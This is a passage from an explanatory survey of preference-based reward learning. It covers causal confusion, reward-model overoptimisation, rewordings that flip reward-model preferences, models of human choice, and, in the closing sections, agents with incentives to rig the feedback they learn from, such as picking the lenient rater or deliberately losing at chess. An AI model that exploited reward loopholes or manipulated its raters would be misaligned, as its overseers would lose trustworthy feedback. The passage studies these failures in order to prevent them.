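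Rewards that people write by hand have loopholes too. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot got the maximum score from a standard walking reward while using only one leg. They then used 200 of their own comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs. This is a good example of what comparisons are for, but it is a demonstration with no measurements, and the people giving the labels already knew what to look for. One leg dragging behind is also easy to see in a one-second clip, whereas no number of comparisons would fix a loophole that people can't see.

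### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A reward network can predict comparisons using features that merely accompany success, an error called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right in the training levels, so an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

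Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated control tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They took a policy that already performed each task well, mixed in different amounts of random action to produce better and worse trajectories, and had a program with the true reward compare every pair. Their largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward network to it, trained a policy on the network for a million steps, and averaged three runs. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the true reward:

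| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward, policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
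| Success, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the network gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the fault lay in the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, faster joints were associated with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight is 0.05 and speeds in the data stay below 10, speed adds at most 0.5 to the reward, which hardly affects any comparison. But an arm spinning at a speed of 500 gets an extra 25 at every step. The network correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below successful ones, but its training data included no arm spinning this fast.

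In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are the same while the spoon is in front of the face. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

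Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task. The scratching reward depends on a combination of contact, movement and force. The network failed to learn this combination even with more data, more parameters and no irrelevant inputs. It improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input showing whether a scratch had happened.

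Leaving an input out of the reward network can be just as damaging. In separate runs of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network's inputs included what happened to the food, and 4% when they didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward network needed it.

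A reward network's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy would be. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than networks with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. Measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means they are equivalent, helps to explain why. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the trajectories used for comparisons (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the policies trained with the two networks (0.71 against 0.60). The larger network's extra capacity went into fitting the region covered by the comparison data.

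These experiments are harsher than typical online learning. The 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 trajectories, so the dataset was less varied than its size suggests. The program also compared whole trajectories, which give less information than short clips about which moment was good. Causal confusion doesn't affect every task. On a running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the good policy higher. Many of the successes of preference learning come from walking and running tasks like this one, so they may be weak evidence about tasks such as feeding.

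### Overoptimisation in language models

The results so far concern games and simulated robots. With language models, researchers can measure how exploitation grows as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from where it started, which is a model that can already answer questions. They measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, which compares the policy's distribution of answers with the original model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward almost always keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a time and then often falls. This fall is called *overoptimisation*.

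Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human raters. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human, used its choices to train other reward models, and trained policies on those. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

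where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting value when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as high. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when the KL divergence is 106, and all of the improvement is gone by 786.

An obvious remedy to try is penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance from that model but did not measurably raise the gold score, so stopping training early would have worked about as well. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on one of their robots, using a classifier that distinguished the policy's behaviour from the comparison data. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the classifier too.

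Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2023 work varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. It also says that earlier research often takes the reward model as given, without examining how much movement the underlying data can support. The question of how much movement the data can support is more useful for someone deciding how long to train between batches of comparisons.

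Leaving out the reward network doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true reward. Direct preference optimisation is the one-step case of IPL, so an agent can probably also exploit IPL's implicit reward, but the paper doesn't test IPL on longer tasks.

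### Do fresh comparisons solve the problem?

When the robot in the first example starts to slide, new clips show it sliding, and a person compares them with clips of walking. The network gets nearly all of those pairs wrong at first, but the labels correct it so that the reward no longer favors sliding. However, these labels only fix the loophole the policy has found. If the corrected network also overrates, say, a cartwheel that the robot has never tried, the policy may find that next. The number of rounds needed depends on how many such errors there are and how many each correction removes.

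The Atari results suggest that a few thousand comparisons can be enough, but a test by Tien and colleagues failed with many more. After training a policy on a flawed reward, they ran 50 rounds of further training. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original trajectories, and continued training the reward network and the policy. Even with their smallest dataset, this adds 445 comparisons per round, or more than 22,000 in total. The policy still performed badly, although the network continued to predict comparisons very accurately. They call the test preliminary, and it could have failed for reasons specific to its setup, such as updating the old network each round instead of fitting a new one.

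In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated feedback for language models much more thoroughly. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference learning with language models.) They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion that supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model compared the answers, and they trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. Most results are averages over eight runs.

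After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive, at least when each round restarted the policy from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the experimenters tried.

The best reward models were trained on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. By the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first, so their advantage could come from the amount of data as well as its freshness. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although this version had only four runs. Comparing current behaviour therefore seems to help even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over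 using the latest one, though ensembles did better with the larger reward models.

When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the original model in every round, results kept improving. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for it to find better ones. Restarting from the original model avoids this, but it discards what the policy has learned and limits how far it can improve.

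The failure to recover looks worrying because the online loop in control tasks normally keeps the same policy throughout, as Christiano and colleagues and PEBBLE do. One difference between the experiments is how long the policy trains between corrections. PEBBLE's walker got new comparisons every 20,000 steps from early in training. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 policy updates per round, long enough to overoptimise badly, and Tien and colleagues added fresh comparisons only after a million steps on the flawed reward. It may be much easier to stop exploitation early than to undo it. These experiments don't test that directly, because they differ in many other ways. A useful experiment would vary the time between batches of comparisons while holding their total number fixed.

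### Flipping a preference without changing the meaning

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests that exploitable errors aren't hard to find even in a good reward model, at least for language models. The study starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and looks for small edits that reverse the ranking. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of each answer that the score is most sensitive to, keeping the meaning the same, until the ranking reverses. In another, the experimenters add a warning to the better answer that it may be misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one that it is safe and helpful.

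The rewording test is more convincing than the second test, because an answer that warns against itself arguably does have a different meaning. Rewording flipped the preference on some pairs for all four reward models in the study, including two that were among the best on a standard benchmark. The edits came from a deliberate search, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary rewording flips a preference, and nobody trained a policy on these reward models. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, and it can run for far longer than the study's search.

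The study also tries to repair the reward models without retraining them. It breaks each model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, and learns a correction to the score from them. On answers about harmful topics, this correction restored the right preference for the two strongest models in 81% and 95% of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 21% and 33% of the reworded pairs. Suppressing the features that the edits activated most raised the figures for reworded pairs to 30% and 44%, but it also made the models misjudge 14% and 23% of the unedited pairs they had ranked correctly before.

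## What if people do not compare behaviour by its total reward?

In most of the experiments so far, the labels were correct but the reward network generalised badly from them. A learned reward can also go wrong because the learner misinterprets the labels, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. The Bradley-Terry model, as preference learning normally uses it, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and ignore what could happen afterwards. It also assumes that their mistakes are random and depend only on the difference between the two totals.

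Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 for each step on paving and 2 for each step on gravel, and earns 50 for going through a gate, which ends the episode. The robot starts on paving, and its best route is three steps across gravel and then one through the gate, for an undiscounted return of 50 − 6 = 44. One of two clips shows the robot crossing the gravel and ends just before the gate. The other shows it walking three steps along the paving in the opposite direction.

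| | Gravel clip | Paving clip |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −6 | −3 |
| Best possible return after the clip | 50 | 41 |
| Sum | 44 | 38 |
| Shortfall from 44 | 0 | 6 |

According to the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the gravel clip only 5% of the time. But most people would surely pick it, because the robot is about to reach the gate. A learner that assumes summed rewards would take this answer as evidence that gravel is better than paving, when it is actually worse.

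### Judging a clip by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total reward in a clip its *partial return*. They propose that people respond instead to *regret*, which measures how far a clip departs from optimal behaviour. (Here it describes a clip, whereas earlier it described a policy.) If actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

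$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V* is the best possible return from a state. This is the last row of the table. The probability of preferring the first segment becomes the logistic function of regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹), so a person who follows this model picks the gravel clip 99.8% of the time.

If outcomes are uncertain, this formula blames the agent for bad luck. Knox and colleagues therefore use a second version, which judges only the decisions:

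$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Q* is the Q-function of the best policy, and A* = Q* − V* is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Under the second formula, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

The difference between the models matters most when clips are short. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash.

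### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged clips of a van crossing a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the reward by 1. The instructions gave these values in dollars, and the workers drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Because the experimenters had taught everyone the reward function, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

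The experimenters excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They tested each model on answers they hadn't used to fit its reward scale. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means the typical probability that each model gave to a person's actual answer was 57%, 54% and 50%.

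Regret therefore describes people better than partial return does, but neither model describes them well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model. A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of about 0.3, which partial return alone can't explain.

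Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the answers and computed the best policy for each. Both models always led to near-optimal policies with large datasets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. The comparison included a second batch of pairs that the experimenters had collected only to help the partial return model. Without this batch, that model produced policies worse than moving at random.

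### What the regret model adds, and what it costs

Answers based on regret can also contain more information. Suppose a person who follows the regret model compares every pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often. Knox and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits these answers best has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof relies on optimal segments having a regret of 0 and all others having more, so the segments the person ranks highest reveal every optimal action. The result holds even if the person never makes a mistake and the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

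Partial return offers no such guarantee. Under it, preferences between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, which matters when episodes vary in length. If each segment contains only one step, the preferences also provide no information about the discount factor. The more favourable result by Skalse and colleagues assumes that the learner knows the discount factor and can compare segments of different lengths.

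A third problem arises when choices are noiseless. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, while a safe action earns 0. The gamble is the better choice, but would be the worse one if the prize were 9. Someone who judges by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, ranking winning above safety and safety above losing. Someone who judges by regret prefers even a losing gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, and the safe action to even a winning gamble when it is 9, so one of their answers is enough to tell the cases apart.

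That answer is informative because the person has already worked out which decision is right. The regret model therefore brings back an assumption from inverse reinforcement learning, that the person knows what optimal behaviour looks like. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the delivery game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was often hard to find. The regret model still fitted better in that game. It might not fit better for a robot's joint torques, because few people could say how a movement compares with the best one.

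The regret model also makes planning necessary again. To predict an answer, the learner needs V* and Q* for its current reward function, and these change whenever that function does. Knox and colleagues approximate them with a fixed library of policies. For each policy, they calculate in advance how much of each reward feature it collects on average. The policy's value under any new reward weights is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value in the library is the estimate of V*. This is fast, but the estimate is too low if the library contains no good policy for those weights.

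### When a reward network learns the advantage

Both models add up a number for each step and pass the difference between the totals through the logistic function. That number is the reward in the partial return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that, if people judge by regret, a "reward network" fitted to their answers in the ordinary way therefore learns an estimate of the optimal advantage.

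In the gravel example, the network would learn 0 for each gravel step towards the gate and −2 for each paving step away from it, because the step away and the step back each have a reward of −1. The true rewards are −2 for a gravel step and −1 for a paving step, so the network ranks the steps in the wrong order as rewards, although it correctly ranks the gravel step as the better decision.

Using the exact advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can have a return above 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V* as the potential. It makes learning easier because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good. In simulations on 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard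 algorithm, learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

This could help explain why human labels sometimes work better than a task's own score, as they did in the racing game Enduro. Raters who judge driving by what it is likely to lead to would favour a driver who is getting closer to overtaking a car, even before the game awards points.

Problems arise because the learned advantage is only an estimate, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine its additive constant. Suppose the estimate is too high by 1.5 at every step. In the gravel example, a step away from the gate then earns −0.5 and a step back earns 1.5. The robot gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, so its best policy is to do this forever and never enter the gate. If the estimate is too low, the agent may end an episode it should have continued.

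Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the estimate. The first runs reinforcement learning with the estimate as the reward, and the second takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. Adding a constant to the estimate does not affect the second method. In 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, with simulated answers based on regret, the two methods performed differently in only 75. Knox and colleagues predicted which method would do better from the highest total reward the agent could earn by returning to a state it had already visited. An agent that treats the estimate as a reward avoids ending the episode if this total is positive and seeks to end it if the total is negative. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs.

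One remedy is to extend clips past the end of an episode with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. Comparisons with these clips give the learner a fixed zero point. In the simulations, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, so the agent could still have an arbitrary bias towards ending the episode or avoiding it.

The same argument applies to language models. Developers often train them as if each reply were a separate one-step task, even when it is part of a longer conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. But if raters judge how good a decision each reply is, the score is an advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. Knox and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't test whether raters judge replies this way.

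### Learning the policy directly from regret

If the comparisons reveal the advantage, the learner may not need a reward. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy directly to the comparisons. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, give two reasons for this approach: there is evidence that people don't judge by summed reward, and it is difficult to run reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

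CPL starts from the formula for the Q-value behind direct preference optimisation, which is α times the log of a probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the state. This extra term is the value of the state, so subtracting it gives the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

(Because the agent pays a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from the reference policy, this version of the advantage can be positive.) CPL puts it into the regret model. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment σ⁺ to σ⁻ is the logistic function of

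$$\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The learner trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning, minimising the cross-entropy loss. For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the policy doubles the probability of all three actions in the preferred clip but leaves those in the other clip unchanged. The difference is 3 × 0.5 × log 2, or about 1.04, so the model assigns a probability of 74% to the person's choice.

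Unlike direct preference optimisation, CPL can handle clips with several steps and different starting states, because the regret model already subtracts the terms that depend only on the state. IPL keeps the summed-reward assumption, so it needs a value function. CPL has no critic that could lag behind a changing reward, but it also produces no reward function that someone could reuse on a different robot. If people actually judge clips by summed reward, CPL wrongly treats their judgements of outcomes as judgements of decisions.

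Gong and colleagues extend CPL to tasks where some behaviour is dangerous. In their datasets, people also label each clip as safe or unsafe, because a comparison based on reward may not show that both clips are unsafe. Their method, PRESA, fits the policy to the comparisons under a constraint learned from the safety labels. PRESA learns from a fixed dataset, so their experiments don't test the regret model in online learning.

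### Rewards that depend on the past or the future

People may instead add up the value of each step, where that value depends on the rest of the clip. Preference Transformer, a 2023 method, replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, so a single important moment can decide the comparison. Both the weights and the rewards can depend on more than the current state and action.

Hindsight Preference Learning, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, makes the reward of each step depend on what happens over the next k steps. It fits this reward to the comparisons in the usual way. To train a policy, it then averages the reward over the futures that could follow a given state and action:

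$$r(s,a) = E_{\text{future} \mid s,a}\big[\,r(s,a \mid \text{future})\,\big]$$

A separate network learns the distribution of futures from a large set of unlabelled recordings. It compresses each future into a short vector because working with complete sequences would be impractical.

Their four comparisons of the gamble and the safe action show why the averaging helps. The gamble appears five times in those comparisons and pays off three times, although its true rate is only 10%. Suppose the reward learned from the labels is 2 when the gamble pays off and −1 when it doesn't. Averaging over the labelled clips gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which makes gambling look better than a safe action worth 0. Averaging over a representative set of recordings, in which the gamble pays off at its true rate, gives 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7.

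Gao and colleagues developed the method for offline learning. In online learning, the likely futures change with the policy, so the averages would have to change too. The agent's reward would then shift even between batches of comparisons.

### Noise or a wrong model?

People also make real mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allow for these by assuming that 10% of answers are random. RIME, a 2024 method for noisy preferences, uses the reward model's predictions to filter out labels that are probably wrong. Both approaches reduce the influence of answers to which the model assigns a very low probability.

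This makes sense if the model of human choice is right. If it is wrong, the most surprising answers may be the most informative. In the gravel example, a learner that knew the true rewards but assumed partial return would give the sensible answer a probability of 5%. A filter might discard that answer as an error, although the person made no mistake. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help to show whether a surprising answer was a random mistake, which would often change the second time, or came from a different way of judging, which would produce the same answer again.

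### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of improving the model, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit it. They used the delivery game again and taught everyone its rewards first. Their three approaches were

- showing people the partial return or regret of each clip while they compared clips;
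- training people to calculate one of these quantities and judge by it, with feedback on practice pairs;
- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The first approach is only a proof of concept, because nobody could display these numbers without already knowing the reward. The experimenters also tested whether the training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The table shows how often the target model, without any randomness, predicted people's answers:

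| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Control | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
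| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. This supports the 2022 result, although many of the same researchers ran both studies. Because regret was already the better predictor without training, there was less room for training to improve agreement with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue contributed to the failure in the new game. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return.

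A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. One question again asked about decision-making. Another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up. Neither significantly shifted answers towards its intended model, but the second shifted them significantly towards regret, so the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict.

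The large effects are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The statistical tests assume that answers are independent, but in most of the experiments each group's answers came from only nine or ten people. The experimenters also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the main experiment on questions. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the experiment that displayed the numbers, the groups judged different mixtures of clip pairs. Pairs from a special batch, in which one clip ended the episode early, made up 46% of those shown to the partial return group and 21% of those shown to the control group.

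Closer agreement with a model usually led to better learned rewards. However, after people were trained on partial return in the original game, their answers fitted that model much better, but the rewards learned from them produced worse policies than those learned from the control group's answers. According to the paper's conclusion, every training intervention brought an improvement, but this one is listed as a deterioration in the summary table. The additive constant probably caused the worse policies, because few pairs included a clip that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included such clips made near-optimal policies more common.

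### Does this change the person to fit the method?

One objection to training people to answer differently is that it could distort what they want to express, and that preference learning should adapt to people instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. They also point out that answers depend on the interface as well as the person's preferences, and that even small design choices can influence them. They argue that even with a perfect model of human choice, it could be worth asking people to follow a different model that makes learning easier or needs less data.

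They also consider the narrower objection that the interventions merely taught people more about the game's rewards. Everyone whose data they kept had passed a comprehension test. In the main experiments, the answers that fitted each model best came from the group trained or prompted towards that model. If one group had simply understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both models best.

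The narrower reply is convincing for the delivery game. The broader one is harder to test because the experimenters gave people the reward function, which left no personal values for the training to change. The rule still conflicted somewhat with people's own judgement. Those trained in the original game to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. On a real task, nobody can observe a person's reward function before and after training, so the claim that it stays the same is an assumption.

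## Can the agent steer the reward it is taught?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately changed people's answers. An agent could also have a reason to change them if it maximises its reward while people are still teaching it what that reward is. It would then be influencing the answers from which the learner infers the reward, rather than exploiting an error in a learned reward it takes as given. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls such influence *feedback tampering*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out which ways of learning a reward give an agent an incentive to do it.

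### A child asks a parent for career advice

A child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose, and the answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function $R_B$ but only 1 under the doctor reward function $R_D$.

A *history* is the agent's sequence of actions and observations, such as asking the mother and hearing "banker". A *reward-learning process* ρ is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ after a complete history $h_n$. The agent also has a prior ξ, which describes its beliefs about the environment, and it picks the policy π that maximises

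$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The history appears twice after the second summation sign. It determines both how well the agent did and which reward function applies. The agent can therefore raise V either by doing better or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that actions can reveal it but not change it. Formally, there has to be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

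$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it expects to learn. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after $h_n$. The condition is that, from any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy π. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's plans for finding out a fact don't change what it expects the fact to be. The reverse isn't always true, as the child's three possible priors show:

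| What the child believes | Expected reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

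With the second prior, the parents may disagree, so the child's reward function depends on which parent it asks. The child can't use this to aim for the easier career, because it doesn't know in advance what each parent would say. With the third prior it does know, and it gets the easier career by asking the mother. An agent is in the same position if it knows which of two raters is more lenient and can choose which one sees its behaviour.

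### Throwing a game of chess

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because it will then be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

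Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. For the second prior, the counterpart's reward is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both parents would say banker, and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D if they would disagree. Being uninfluenceable guarantees that the reward is a fact about the environment, but someone still has to choose the right fact. The chess process, for example, also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and an agent that optimised it would still lose the game on purpose.

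A riggable process can even lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the child has the third prior, and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking the father would have given 1 more under both the banker and doctor rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a strictly dominated choice if the process is unriggable. They also prove that any riggable process can be given different reward functions, with the same rule for selecting among them, that lead the optimal agent to make one. So a riggable process that seems harmless with one set of reward functions may fail with another.

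### Asking what the person would have said

Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can put its own reward function in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched it on, changing the contents achieves nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They pick a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

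$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

They tested this with Q-learning on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move costs 0.1, and until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is half banker and half doctor. The default policy goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent:

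| Situation | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

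In the first case, the ordinary agent can predict what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear her answer before it counts. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would lower the reward it expects. The counterfactual agent does at least as well every time, partly because the experimenters defined the true reward by what that agent optimises.

The remedy is harder to apply to the walking robot. If the default policy is that of an untrained robot flailing on the floor, the counterfactual reward comes from comparisons of flailing, and online learning loses its main advantage. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

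In another uninfluenceable design, the agent treats the person's true reward as a hidden fact and the person's answers as evidence about it. The design depends on a correct model of how people answer, and the usual models don't cover answers that the agent has manipulated. The agent also has an incentive to gather more information, which could lead it to interrogate someone who would rather be left alone.

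Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Online preference learning appears to fit this description. But whether an agent acts on the incentive to rig the process depends on the training algorithm.

### Would an ordinary algorithm learn to do this?

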